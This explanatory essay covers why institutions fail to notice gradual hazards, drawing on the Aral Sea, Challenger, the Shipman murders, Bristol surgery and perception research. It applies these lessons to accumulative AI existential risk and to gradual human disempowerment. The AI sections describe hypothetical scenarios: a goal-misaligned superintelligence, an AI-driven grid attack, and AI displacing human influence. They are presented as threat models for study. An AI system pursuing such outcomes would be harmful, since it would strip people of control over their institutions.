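# How institutions fail to notice gradually accumulating AI risks

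## What a gradual risk is, and which AI risks are said to be gradual

A slow-onset hazard is a danger that builds through small, cumulative changes and has no clear starting event. Antibiotic resistance and the decline of fish stocks are examples. Institutions tend to respond to such hazards later than to sudden ones, and sometimes not at all. Several researchers now argue that part of the danger from artificial intelligence (AI) is of this kind, and could come from many modest harms or from a long series of changes that each look reasonable at the time. If so, much depends on whether anyone is in a position to notice, and older hazards so far offer more evidence on that question than AI does.

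The Aral Sea in Central Asia is a well-measured example of gradual loss. In 1960 it was the fourth largest lake in the world. Over the next three decades Soviet planners took increasing amounts of water from the two rivers that feed it, the Amu Darya and the Syr Darya, to irrigate cotton and other crops. *The Aral Sea* (Micklin, Aladin and colleagues, 2020) puts its surface at 67,499 square kilometres in 1960, 60,200 in 1971, 55,700 in 1976 and 39,734 in 1989. The sea lost 41 per cent of its surface in those 29 years, but an average of under 2 per cent a year. By the 1990s about half the sea had gone, and by 2014 roughly nine-tenths. According to Seventeen Moments in Soviet History's *Desiccation of the Aral Sea*, the old port of Muynak was 10 kilometres from the water by 1970, 40 by 1980 and 70 by 1995.

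In *Creeping environmental problems in the Aral Sea basin*, Michael Glantz calls changes like this creeping environmental problems. Each day is not much worse than the last, and the next will probably not be much worse either, so people have no new reason on any given day to behave differently. But the small changes add up, and at some point they "suddenly" look like major damage.

Glantz describes five steps between the start of such a change and a response to it. (He calls them thresholds, a word used more narrowly below.) First, people notice the change but don't see it as a problem. It may even look like progress, as when somebody clears a corner of a mangrove forest for a shrimp pond. Second, some people decide it is a problem, while others disagree and point to the scientific uncertainty. Third, it becomes a crisis, usually with a whistle-blower or a campaigner and a lot of press coverage.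 Fourth, people accept that something must be done, though policy makers can still put it off. Fifth, they act, but this may only slow the damage.

The scheme describes change but is not a forecasting tool. Glantz gives no figures for how long each step takes, and concedes that people can often identify the important turning points only after passing them. Awareness of the change is only the first of the five steps, so the scheme does show how much can go wrong after somebody has noticed.

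### Threat and attention

Crisis researchers have extended the idea beyond the environment. Boin, Ekengren and Rhinard (2020), in *Hiding in Plain Sight*, define a creeping crisis as "a threat to widely shared societal values or life-sustaining systems" that develops over time and across places, is foreshadowed by smaller events, receives varying attention, and is only partly addressed by the authorities.

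A threat and the attention people pay to it can change separately. After an earthquake they rise together, but in a creeping crisis the threat can grow for years while attention stays flat or jumps for reasons that have little to do with the threat. Boin and colleagues give the example of AIDS, which the Reagan administration began to treat as a full-blown health crisis only after the film star Rock Hudson died of it in 1985. Another example is organised crime in the Netherlands, which experts had warned about for years but politicians made a priority only after a gunman killed the lawyer Derk Wiersum outside his Amsterdam home in September 2019. In neither case had the underlying danger suddenly multiplied. Attention can also fall while the threat grows, for instance when officials deal competently with a symptom and people relax.

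Part of their explanation is that a creeping crisis may be nobody's job. Regulators handle risks that people already agree are risks, emergency managers handle open crises, and a creeping crisis is neither. Politicians also have a reason to avoid declaring a crisis, since whoever declares it will be held responsible for it.

Boin and colleagues do not conclude that acting earlier is always better. Some problems go away on their own, and a government that takes drastic measures while the damage is still uncertain can lose the public's trust. All of their opening cases did become crises, which makes the delay look more foolish than it probably felt at the time. An official facing a long list of possible crises cannot tell which will matter.

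### Three ways to fail

Institutions can fail to respond to slow hazards in at least three ways. Sometimes nobody measures the change, sometimes people measure it but misread the result, and sometimes they understand the warning but nobody acts. Fixing one of these problems does little to fix the others.

The Aral Sea's water level, the main quantity to measure, had been recorded accurately and regularly since 1910. But Soviet scientists did not detect the big storms of salt and dust blowing off the dry seabed until 1975, when the storms showed up on satellite images.

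Micklin's *Desiccation of the Aral Sea* (1988) recounts that experts had expected a hard crust of sodium chloride to form on the exposed seabed and hold the more toxic salts in place. No such crust formed, and by the 1980s the wind was carrying off an estimated 43 million tonnes of salt a year, some of it onto farmland in the Amu Darya delta. A few scientists had warned of serious damage, but even they underestimated it.

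The Soviet government also failed to act on evidence of the Aral Sea's decline. According to EBSCO's *Supreme Soviet Declares the Aral Sea a Disaster Area*, the Council of Ministers responded to falling fish catches in the mid-1960s by recommending a coordinated approach to the region's resources, but no action followed. In 1975 a commission concluded that irrigation at the current rate would eventually reduce the sea to a small, very salty remnant, but irrigation still expanded.

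The planners of the 1950s and 1960s had predicted that the sea would shrink, and a number of experts thought this was worthwhile because a cubic metre of river water earned far more on a cotton field than in the lake. It is hard to call this a failure to notice, since the planners accepted the shrinking in advance, though they misjudged how much harm it would do. Glantz adds that the harm fell on other people, since nobody in Moscow lost a livelihood when the commercial catch fell from 48,000 tonnes in 1957 to nothing by the early 1980s. Some slow hazards persist because the people in charge are content with them, and better monitoring alone would not have changed that.

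Covid-19 is a purer case of inaction. The political scientist Magnus Ekengren notes in *Imagining the consequences of creeping crises* (Swedish Defence University, 2021) that the authorities had ranked pandemics among the greatest threats for years and knew the virus was spreading abroad, yet moved slowly until March 2020. He thinks they were slow because officials could not picture when the threat would arrive or what it would do locally. That seems plausible, but it is hard to separate from the simpler explanation that early measures are expensive and unpopular.

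### Indicators, baselines and triggers

Three terms help describe where a warning system broke down. An indicator is a quantity that people measure repeatedly to track a risk, such as the water level of the Aral Sea. The baseline is the past level they compare each new measurement to. A threshold is a value of the indicator that they choose in advance as significant. It need not mark a natural break. Glantz points out that climate scientists settled on a doubling of carbon dioxide as a reference point, although nothing in particular happens in the atmosphere at that level.

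A trigger is a threshold that someone has tied in advance to a named action by a named body. A two-metre fall in the sea's level is a threshold, and a rule that the water ministry must then cut withdrawals by a tenth would have made it a trigger. The Soviet authorities had an excellent indicator, but neither Micklin nor Glantz describes anything resembling a trigger.

Lead time is the time between a warning and the harm it warns of. A false alarm is a warning that comes when the underlying risk has not risen. Increasing lead time tends to increase false alarms, and the Aral Sea records show how much the choice of baseline can matter. The water level varied by less than a metre between 1910 and 1960, but by 4 to 4.5 metres between the middle of the eighteenth century and 1960. From 1960 to 1971 it fell by about 2.4 metres, an average of about 21 centimetres a year, and after that it fell faster.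 The sea was outside the normal range of the fifty-year record by about 1965 but stayed within that of the two-century record until about 1975, so using the shorter record as the baseline would have given about ten more years of lead time from the same readings.

The longer baseline is defensible, because rivers vary. A run of dry years in the 1970s cut the flow from the mountains by roughly a quarter, so weather caused some of the fall. Setting the threshold closer to the baseline gives more warning but also more false alarms. Comparing each year only with the year before is the one clearly bad option. This is a shifting baseline, the habit of taking recent, already changed conditions as normal. It might never have raised an alarm about the Aral Sea.

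### Accumulative AI risk

Much of the writing on the worst AI risks concerns a single event. An existential risk is one that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects, and in the standard account it comes from a superintelligent system, one far more capable than people, that pursues a badly chosen goal. In the best-known illustration, a machine told to make paperclips takes over the world's resources to make more. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, calls this account the decisive hypothesis and contrasts it with an accumulative hypothesis, in which a series of smaller disruptions gradually weakens the systems society depends on until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse.

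The two cases differ in how the damage spreads. The superintelligence is a single source of damage that affects everything at once and grows stronger with each success. In the accumulative case, many ordinary AI systems each disrupt one part of the economy, politics or the military. These disruptions interact and amplify one another, and society gradually loses its ability to recover. It then collapses under a shock that a healthier society would have absorbed.

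Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040. Fabricated media have wrecked public debate, surveillance has spread to democracies, automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and household devices have become a route for attacks on infrastructure. An AI-driven cyberattack then blacks out power grids on three continents. Markets crash, riots follow, governments are too busy with their own breakdowns to coordinate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars. Kasirzadeh invented the figures for this thought experiment, and they are not forecasts.

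One objection Kasirzadeh considers is that civilisations have collapsed before without the species dying out, so a collapse need not be existential. The reply is that earlier collapses were local, whereas the modern world is connected tightly enough for failures to spread everywhere, as Covid-19 did. This establishes that a collapse could be global, but gives less reason to think it would be permanent, which the definition requires.

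The other objection is that nobody could track so many interacting harms. The paper answers that this complexity is a reason to build better monitoring, with a network of bodies that each watch a sector and share what they find, somewhat as financial regulators watch for risks to the whole banking system. This is sensible, but the paper leaves open how to set the critical thresholds, and the time axis on its chart of rising disruption has no units. It also does not yet provide an indicator for measuring how much risk has accumulated.

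### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a different risk that is harder to monitor. Gradual disempowerment is the step-by-step loss of human influence over the economy, the state and culture as AI replaces human participation. It does not require any AI system to seize power or even to malfunction.

Kulveit and colleagues start from the observation that economies, states and cultures serve people tolerably well. They attribute some of this to deliberate control, since people vote, strike and choose what to buy, but more of it to the fact that these systems cannot run without people. Firms need workers, and other firms compete for the money those workers spend. (In the United States, labour receives around 60 per cent of GDP, and consumer spending makes up around 70 per cent.) States need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, which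 gives even autocrats a reason to educate their subjects and keep them reasonably content. Even a vicious ideology needs living followers, which limits how much it can harm them. This dependence is easy to overlook because it has always existed.

Suppose AI does more and more of the work, because it is cheaper and firms that don't use it lose out to firms that do. Institutions then depend less on people, and people have less deliberate control over them. A strike has little effect when the employer does not need the strikers, and a state funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to care what its citizens want. Where a system already rewards something bad for people, such as addictive media, AI pursues that reward more efficiently.

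The losses also reinforce each other. Companies that gain from replacing people can spend the gains on influencing law and public opinion, which makes further replacement easier. At the end of the process, people can no longer command resources or affect outcomes, and perhaps can't even secure their own subsistence. Kulveit and colleagues count that as an existential catastrophe and say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing it.

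This is hard to monitor because the usual indicators could look fine for a long time. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish absolute disempowerment, in which people struggle to meet basic needs, from relative disempowerment, in which people grow richer while their share of influence shrinks. The economy would boom throughout the relative version. In a simplified model of theirs, wages rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete. A finance ministry that watched growth and wages would draw the wrong conclusion from accurate figures. Kasirzadeh's accumulating harms would at least produce incidents to count, whereas each step toward disempowerment might register as an improvement.

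The argument depends most on the claim that people who lose their economic role will also lose political influence. But rights and institutions might outlast the conditions that produced them, at least for a while. This is hard to test because no society has yet managed without the labour of its people.

### Would people push back?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, accuses both accounts of technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and society receives the results. Jedlička argues that in these scenarios every feedback loop makes matters worse and societies slide towards catastrophe without serious opposition, although people throughout the history of technology have organised, resisted, reinterpreted what was happening and changed its course. Jedlička lists social mechanisms that could redirect the path, including political mobilisation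 and counter-mobilisation, differences between regimes, and people's tendency to do the opposite of what they feel pressured to do.

The mere expectation of very powerful AI could also set off a social upheaval before the technology arrives, just as a bank fails if enough depositors believe it will, whatever the state of its books. This upheaval is the "social singularity" of the title.

The criticism is fair in that the scenarios contain little politics, but it overstates the case. Kulveit and colleagues do ask whether people would notice and coordinate, and they answer that economic power would work against the attempt. Kasirzadeh's chart of accumulating disruption zigzags to allow for partial recoveries. A corrective force may also be too slow. Micklin pointed out in 1988 that as the Aral Sea shrank, it would lose less water to evaporation, which would push it back towards balance, but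 that this balance was probably decades away. Public resistance to AI might be much faster, but people have to notice a change before they can mobilise against it.

*AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, offers a more optimistic reply. It argues that AI methods, useful applications and adoption each advance at their own speed. Methods can improve quickly while adoption remains slow, because people have to change their habits and organisations have to rearrange their work. Electricity took nearly 40 years to show up in productivity statistics after Edison opened his first central power station, because factories had to be redesigned around it. In August 2024 about 40 per cent of American adults were using generative AI, but only for an estimated 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours.

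Narayanan and Kapoor expect the large economic effects to take decades. They expect people to move to tasks that machines do not yet do, and a growing share of jobs to consist of controlling AI. Kulveit and colleagues dispute that people will be able to move in this way, because if AI can replace human thinking almost everywhere, there may be few tasks left to move to. The usage figures are now more than two years old and AI systems have become far more capable since, although Narayanan and Kapoor say their argument holds however fast the methods improve.

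If they are right about the speed, slow adoption would give institutions useful lead time, but thirty years of accurate readings from the Aral Sea suggest that having time does not ensure that they use it. Adoption is held back by the hospitals, firms and offices that would use AI, while mostly different bodies would have to notice its wider effects. When those bodies are slow, the response is late and adoption continues in the meantime.

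A gradual risk can also develop quickly. Glantz counts droughts, which develop over months, as creeping problems alongside global warming, which takes decades or centuries. In both, each step is small compared with the total. If the Aral Sea had shrunk as much each week as it actually did each year, the steps would have been the same size, but the decline from 1960 to 1989 would have taken 29 weeks. An agency that published its figures once a year could have missed the entire decline.

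## How people and voters respond to slow change

Publishing figures more often helps only if readers can see the change in them. Psychologists have used graphs, coloured dots and jars of coins to test whether people notice such changes. Political scientists have studied how voters treat officials who prevent a harm and officials who clean up after one. Much of this work reaches similar conclusions, but the evidence is uneven, and a well-known experiment on gradual misconduct has failed to replicate.

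### How soon strange weather seems normal

In *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception*, Moore, Obradovich and colleagues (2019) estimated how fast a baseline shifts. From 2.18 billion tweets posted in the continental United States between March 2014 and November 2016, they counted those about the weather in each county each week. They also compared each week's temperature with that county's average for the same week in the 1980s. Some places and seasons had warmed a lot since then and others hardly at all, so the researchers could check whether an unusual temperature drew less comment where similar temperatures had recently been more common.

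In the coldest quarter of the data, an unusually cold week normally led people to comment more on the weather, but not in counties that had had such cold for more than five years in a row. People seemed to base their idea of normal on the weather of two to eight years earlier, especially two to four. Comment on hot, humid weather faded even faster, though that estimate is less precise.

In a study by Moore and colleagues, people stopped remarking on extreme temperatures but still suffered from them. The researchers wanted to know whether people had stopped because they had adapted, for instance by buying an air conditioner, and the heat no longer bothered them. They measured the mood of tweets that had nothing to do with weather and found that extreme temperatures made people gloomier, even after five to ten years of exposure.

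The researchers then applied their moving baseline to climate projections that assume very high emissions. Warming over this century is very large compared with the 1981 to 2010 average, but a typical year is only slightly warmer than what people would remember, and about a quarter of years are cooler than expected.

This was an observational study of people who post on Twitter with their location attached. Someone can stop posting about the heat and still know from the news that the climate is warming. The main results held under changes to the statistical model, but those checks used the same dataset and aren't a replication. The hot-weather result was also much weaker when the researchers included drier places.

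### Temperatures and frozen lakes

The same trend can look mild or alarming depending on how someone draws it. *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change* (Liu, Snell and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 799 people recruited online, who were told about a fictional town where people skate on a lake in winter. Half saw a graph of the town's average winter temperature each year from 1939 to 2019, and the others saw only whether the lake had frozen each year. The researchers generated the graphs in pairs with equally strong trends, so neither group had better evidence of warming.

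On a scale from 1 to 10, people who saw the lake graph rated climate change's effect on the town at 7.5 on average, while people who saw the temperatures rated it at 6.6. The gap is a modest 0.40 standard deviations (a measure of how much individual answers vary), with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.26 to 0.54. Oddly, people who saw the lake graph also thought the temperature had changed more than people who saw the actual temperatures did.

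Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment with 440 new participants and got the same result. They got it again when they drew a trend line through the temperatures, so it is unlikely that people had just missed the slope. When they used records from five real lakes, with 247 participants, the averages were 7.8 and 6.7. These replications help rule out luck, but they are weaker evidence than independent ones because the original team ran them.

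Part of the explanation seems to be that people see sudden changes that aren't there. In a further experiment with 398 people, 73 per cent of those who saw a lake graph reported a point where the pattern changed sharply, against 56 per cent of those who saw temperatures. Neither graph had such a point, because the researchers had generated both with a constant rate of change. People who thought they saw one also rated the impact of climate change higher.

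A careful statistician could make the same mistake. Liu and colleagues wrote a model that takes each year in turn and calculates how well the data fit one pattern before it and another after it. A pattern is a probability of freezing for the lake data, and an average with some scatter around it for the temperatures. The model also tended to find sharper breaks in the lake data, because a slow rise in temperature can look like ordinary scatter. When the researchers set the model to assume less scatter than there really was, it found sharper breaks in the temperatures too.

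The result gives some support to reporting whether an indicator has crossed a threshold as well as its latest value. But some of the extra alarm comes from people perceiving a sudden change that never happened, and Liu and colleagues recommend showing both kinds of graph together where possible. Participants also saw eighty years of data at once, in a task that took about two minutes. People living beside the lake would get one data point a year, and nobody knows whether the yes-or-no format would still raise their alarm after ten years.

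### Categories that stretch and shrink

Counting incidents raises a different problem, because someone has to decide what counts. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (2018), Levari, Gilbert and colleagues showed 22 Harvard students a thousand dots, one at a time, in shades from very purple to very blue, and asked whether each was blue. After 200 dots, the researchers made blue dots rarer for some students, who then began to call dots blue that they had earlier called purple. Students who saw a steady mix did not change their judgments.

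Warning people that blue dots would become rarer did not remove the effect, nor did telling them to be consistent or paying them for it. Levari and colleagues found the same pattern when threatening faces became rarer among 800 computer-generated faces, and when unethical studies became rarer among 240 research proposals. They suggest this is one reason people who work to reduce a social problem may not recognise their own success.

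Only one of the seven studies tested what happens when the thing being judged becomes more common, as a growing hazard does. As blue dots became more common, people became less likely to call a given dot blue. If incident reviewers behave similarly, they will stop counting borderline cases just as those cases become frequent, and the official total will rise more slowly than the problem. However, one study of coloured dots is weak evidence for how reviewers would behave.

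There is also evidence for the opposite effect. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) note that many studies, mostly of people searching images for a target, find that people miss more targets when targets are rare, because they become more reluctant to call an ambiguous item a target. By that logic, as incidents became more common, reviewers would become more willing to flag ambiguous cases. Both lines of research suggest that a real reviewer's standard can drift, but predicting the direction would be rash.

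The original paper repeated its basic result several times with small variations, but there is less independent confirmation. FORRT's *Prevalence-induced concept change* page, part of an open-science project that collects candidates for replication, lists the study as nominated, with a researcher still looking for collaborators.

### Misconduct by small steps

The experiment that seems to fit slow hazards best is also the least reliable. In the first of four studies in *When misconduct goes unnoticed*, Gino and Bazerman (2009) had 76 people act as auditors, looking at photographs of a jar holding about $10 in pennies and approving or rejecting someone else's estimate of the amount. Half saw accurate estimates for ten rounds and then a jump to $14, while for the others the estimates rose by about 40 cents a round until they reached $14. From the eleventh round on, both groups judged identical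 estimates.

Participants earned 4 per cent of any estimate they approved, but faced a one-in-ten chance of a check, with a $5 fine if the estimate was more than 10 per cent out. Approving a $14 estimate earned 56 cents against an expected fine of 50 cents, so participants gained slightly by approving a figure they knew was wrong. Both groups had the same incentive, yet over the last six rounds people approved 52 per cent of the inflated estimates after a gradual rise and 24 per cent after a jump. The difference is about 0.86 standard deviations, roughly twice the effect of the frozen lake.

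Bazerman wrote in February 2025 that he had "lost faith in the paper's claims" and that a direct replication of a representative study from it had not confirmed the original results. His statement appears on Many Co-Authors, a site where people who published with Francesca Gino report where the data came from. According to the same page, Gino was involved in collecting the data for all four studies and Bazerman never had the raw data. The paper is also in FORRT's *Failed replications*, a list of findings that have failed every recorded replication attempt.

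One failure doesn't prove that the effect is absent everywhere, but the 52 and 24 per cent figures are not established. Research on whether gradual change makes people more likely to do wrong themselves is mixed. In four experiments reported in *The Road to Bribery and Corruption*, people were more likely to commit severe corruption when they got the chance straight away than when they had worked up to it through minor acts. Some other experiments have found that gradual change does make cheating easier.

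The better evidence for drifting standards comes from a case history. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan studied why NASA kept flying the space shuttle with a known fault in the rubber O-rings that sealed the joints of its booster rockets. Hot gas was not supposed to damage the rings, but engineers found damage after the second flight, in 1981. They analysed it, concluded that there was still a margin of safety, and flew again. When later flights came back with damage too, they treated the earlier flights as evidence that it was tolerable. On the cold morning of 28 January 1986, a joint failed and seven people died. Vaughan called the process the normalisation of deviance, in which a group comes to treat a departure from its own standard as normal because previous departures did no harm. Gino and Bazerman's experiment would have been only a partial laboratory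 version of this, since the engineers had mostly followed NASA's rules and were not cheating. The engineers also recorded the damage flight by flight, so they had the measurements but failed to interpret them as a warning. This is still only one case, and people study it because it ended in disaster. Other organisations have presumably tolerated similar anomalies for decades without harm.

### Underestimating exponential growth

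Some hazards start slowly and then speed up. A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor each period, like a debt at compound interest or a virus in its early spread. If it doubles every year and reaches a dangerous level in year ten, it was half that level in year nine and an eighth in year seven. Most of the growth comes at the end, when little time is left to prepare.

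People are bad at extrapolating exponential growth. In the series 3, 7, 20, 55, 148, each number is about 2.7 times the one before, so five steps later the series reaches about 22,000. Someone who adds the last increase, 93, five more times gets 613, less than 3 per cent of the right answer. In *Misperception of exponential growth* (1975), William Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria gave people series of this kind to continue. It was not unusual for two-thirds of them to give less than a tenth of the correct figure. Explaining exponential growth beforehand did not help.

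Wagenaar and Sagaria's data fit a simple account of the error, in which people underestimate the growth factor, sense that their answer is too low, and adjust it upwards by much too little. Adding is easier to do mentally than multiplying repeatedly, and the two give similar results over a short stretch, so the habit seldom causes problems in everyday life. The evidence for this finding is much stronger than for the one about misconduct. Victor Stango and Jonathan Zinman showed in 2009 that the same bias could explain why households underestimate both the interest rate on a loan and the future value of savings. In 2020 Joris Lammers and colleagues found that Americans thought of the spread of Covid-19 as roughly linear, and that correcting them increased support for social distancing.

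Forecasts of AI may be a recent example. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of predictions. The general public and superforecasters (people with an unusually good record at prediction) were furthest off. AI experts did better but still underestimated progress, and the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count the companies had reached $100 billion by July. Todd, who had been more bullish than most, predicted a top score of 32 per cent by the end of the year on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, but the best score had reached 94 per cent by September.

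These errors go in the direction that the bias predicts, but the bias may not have caused them. Superforecasters know what an exponential curve is, and many of them probably made the reasonable but wrong assumption that growth would slow down, as it eventually does in most technologies. A test score also can't grow exponentially for long, because it stops at 100 per cent. The evidence also covers only one technology over 18 months. The cause may hardly matter to an institution, since a plan based on the superforecasters' figures would have been late either way.

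### What the laboratory leaves out

Unlike a student judging dots by eye, an institution can write a definition down, keep the figures from the first year, and ask a second person to check. A laboratory that measured colour with an instrument would have kept classifying the same dots as blue. The experiments therefore show which mistakes an individual official is likely to make, but not whether the organisation around that official would catch them.

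Good records might not be enough to make an institution notice slow change. The United States has excellent weather records, and the people in Moore and colleagues' data could have looked up the 1980s at any time, but they judged by recent memory anyway. Organisations also have problems of their own. Staff retire and their replacements start from a later baseline, a pattern that fisheries scientists know well. Engineers have launch dates to meet, and an official who raises an alarm may annoy a superior. None of the experiments lasted long enough, or put enough at stake, to reproduce these conditions. Vaughan's account of the shuttle programme covers years of real decisions, but nobody can test whether a different rule about O-rings would have changed them.

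For public bodies, the larger omission is that the people in charge answer to voters.

### Relief wins votes, preparedness does not

In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009), Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra compared county-level results in American presidential elections with federal spending on natural disasters. Voters rewarded the president's party for spending on disaster relief but gave it no detectable credit for spending on preparedness. Presidents therefore had a stronger electoral incentive to fund relief, even though Healy and Malhotra estimate that each dollar spent on preparedness saved about 15 dollars in future damage.

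The estimate of 15 dollars is an average for the kind of projects the government was funding under a small programme, so the next ten billion dollars might not do as well. The study is also observational, and counties that receive preparedness money may differ from others in ways the analysis didn't account for.

Evidence from Germany also suggests that voters reward disaster relief. Michael Bechtel and Jens Hainmueller studied the government's response to the Elbe flood of August 2002 and estimated that it raised the governing party's vote in the affected areas by 7 percentage points in the election weeks later. A quarter of that gain lasted until the 2005 election, and by 2009 it was gone. The finding that voters don't reward preparedness is harder to confirm, because a small effect might have gone undetected.

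Calling voters "myopic" may be a little unfair. They can see a relief payment, but they can't see the flood damage that a levee prevented, and they can't easily tell a useful levee from a wasteful one. Preparation for slow hazards is even harder to judge. After a flood, people can ask who had prepared, but when a government prevents a gradual decline, no event prompts that question, even years later.

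### Waiting for a disaster

Public attention to a problem also tends to fade before anyone solves it. The economist Anthony Downs described the usual pattern in *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972). At first experts worry about the problem, but the public mostly ignores it. Then a dramatic event alarms people, who are confident that society can fix the problem quickly. Next they learn what a solution would cost, and that many of them benefit from the arrangements causing the problem. Interest declines as they become discouraged or bored, and another issue takes its place. Downs thought the effort was not all wasted, since agencies and programmes set up during the alarm often survive it.

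Downs thought an issue was likely to go through this cycle if it harmed a minority, arose from arrangements that benefited a majority or a powerful few, and was not exciting enough to hold an audience. Gradual harms from AI fit the first two conditions fairly well. The third is less clear, because AI is constantly in the news, though a new model makes a better story than a slow loss of skill among the people who use it.

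In *After Disaster* (1997), the political scientist Thomas Birkland defined a focusing event as one that is sudden and fairly rare, does harm or reveals the possibility of greater harm, affects a particular place or group, and becomes known to officials and the public at about the same time. The timing matters because it prevents officials and industry from managing the story first. The *Exxon Valdez* oil spill of 1989 was a focusing event. Congress had argued over oil-spill legislation for more than a decade before the spill, and passed the Oil Pollution Act the following year.

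But a disaster doesn't guarantee reform. Birkland found that earthquakes led to more discussion of prevention than hurricanes did, largely because seismologists and engineers had formed a community that was ready with proposals. No comparable group existed for hurricanes, and Congress talked mostly about relief after them.

Chatham House, the London foreign-policy institute, argued in 2026 that it may take a crisis to bring about global coordination on AI. The record so far partly supports this. Governments did begin to coordinate without a disaster. In November 2023, a year after the release of ChatGPT, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration on the risks of advanced AI. That looks like Downs's stage of alarm, set off by an impressive product instead of an accident. But the declaration was not binding, and two summits later,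 in Paris in February 2025, the United States and Britain declined to sign the closing statement.

A crisis might not produce them. Covid-19 was a very large focusing event, yet governments spent much of it competing for masks and vaccines. Members of the World Health Organization did not adopt a pandemic agreement until May 2025, and they left the rules on sharing samples of dangerous germs for later. Birkland's comparison of earthquakes and hurricanes suggests that the outcome would depend heavily on whether somebody had a workable proposal ready before the crisis.

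A more basic difficulty with the argument is that gradual risks may not produce a crisis. Gradual disempowerment, for example, could run its course without any focusing event. An event can also direct attention to the wrong part of the problem. After an AI-driven attack on a power grid, governments would probably write rules about such attacks.

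## Deaths under one doctor: finding a slow rise in noisy records

Harold Shipman, a family doctor who spent most of his career in Hyde, near Manchester, murdered patients for more than twenty years without causing a focusing event. Most of his victims were elderly women, and he typically killed them in their homes by injecting them with diamorphine, a strong opiate. According to The National Archives, Dame Janet Smith, the judge who led the public inquiry, concluded in 2005 that he had killed about 250 people between 1971 and 1998, of whom she could identify 218.

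A doctor who had treated a patient could certify the cause of death, so Shipman signed the certificates of people he had murdered. A cremation needed a second doctor's signature, but this was often a formality. The Shipman Inquiry found that death registration, cremation certification and the coroners had all failed to deter or detect him. Each of these checks looked at one death at a time, and a single old person dying of heart disease was not suspicious, so they missed how many of his patients were dying.

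The Office for National Statistics had the register of deaths, and the health service had the lists of patients registered with each doctor. Linking the two would have made it possible to count the deaths among each GP's patients, but this was nobody's job, and Spiegelhalter and Best (2004) point out in *Shipman's statistical legacy* that death rates for individual GPs had never been available. In 2001 Richard Baker, a professor of medicine, compared the death certificates Shipman had signed with those signed by other local GPs. He estimated an excess of 175 women and 49 men aged 65 or over. A year later, the inquiry examined the cases and confirmed almost exactly that number of victims in the same age group.

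In March 1998 Linda Reynolds, a GP at a neighbouring practice, told the coroner she was worried about how many of Shipman's patients were dying. A detective inspector investigated, found no substance in her concerns and closed the case on 17 April. The Shipman Inquiry's *Second Report* records that Shipman killed three more patients before his arrest. The police arrested him that September only because the last victim's daughter, a solicitor, reported that he had forged her mother's will.

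### Children's heart surgery at Bristol

Poor care rather than crime caused the excess deaths at the Bristol Royal Infirmary, and far more people had seen the figures. The Bristol Royal Infirmary Inquiry's *Final Report* (2001) estimates that 30 to 35 more children under one died after open-heart surgery there between 1991 and 1995 than would have died at a typical English unit. In five of the seven years from 1988 to 1994, the death rate was roughly double that elsewhere.

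The report describes Bristol as "awash with data". The surgeons logged their operations, sent yearly returns to a national register and got national averages back. Stephen Bolsin, an anaesthetist, wrote to the chief executive in 1990 and then collected figures of his own, which he showed to more and more colleagues. Nobody told him he was wrong to do this, but he was told to check his information and discuss it. By 1992 a member and an official of the national group that oversaw specialist centres also had evidence of high mortality, but did not share it with the rest of the group. The hospital did not formally stop the operations until 1995.

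Nobody was checking the quality of care. The national group thought the health authorities or the Royal College of Surgeons were doing it, and the college thought the group or the hospital was.

*An initial synthesis of statistical sources* (Spiegelhalter, 1999), prepared for the inquiry, found that six separate data sources gave a fairly similar picture. Hospital records showed 62 deaths after open-heart operations at Bristol between 1991 and March 1995, about 34 more than expected. The records' flaws were therefore a poor reason to have ignored them.

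The inquiry thought Bristol had failed to improve, but had not necessarily got worse. Death rates fell at other hospitals over these years but not at Bristol. A manager who compared Bristol only with its own past might have seen nothing wrong, so the baseline had to come from other hospitals. The surgeons had national figures by 1990, but they took comfort from their own good results that year, which turned out to be an exception.

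Bristol was less conspicuous than it looks in hindsight, at least in its mortality among children over one year old. Spiegelhalter found that one other centre had similar excess mortality in that age group.

### Two kinds of alarm

About 1.1 per cent of people in Britain died each year in the 1990s, so a doctor with 3,600 patients, roughly the length of Shipman's list, would expect about 40 deaths a year. The number varies by chance, and if deaths are independent, its standard deviation is about the square root of the expected number, here 6.3. Statisticians often express a reading as a z-score, the number of standard deviations it lies above the baseline. A year with 50 deaths has a z-score of 10 divided by 6.3, or about 1.6.

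A single-reading alarm fires when one value is far from the baseline, usually more than three standard deviations away. For this doctor, it would take 59 deaths in a year. He could murder 18 patients in an otherwise average year without setting it off, and do the same the next year, because each year's count is checked separately.

A cumulative sum chart keeps a running total of the deviations:

S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + z(t) − k)

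S(t) is the total after reading t, and the chart signals when S passes a limit, h. Subtracting the allowance k at each reading stops ordinary noise from building up. Analysts often set k to half the rise they want to detect, so k = 0.5 for a rise of one standard deviation. The total can't fall below zero, so a long run of good results can't offset bad ones later.

*Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a textbook chapter, gives an example with a baseline of 50 and a standard deviation of 5. The true average rises by about 1.3 standard deviations after the seventh reading. With k = 0.5 and h = 5, the chart runs as follows.

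| Reading | Value | z | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.2 | −1.96 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 56.2 | 1.24 | 0.74 |
| 3 | 51.2 | 0.25 | 0.49 |
| 4 | 60.7 | 2.14 | 2.13 |
| 5 | 45.2 | −0.95 | 0.67 |
| 6 | 49.8 | −0.03 | 0.14 |
| 7 | 52.5 | 0.50 | 0.14 |
| 8 | 59.8 | 1.95 | 1.59 |
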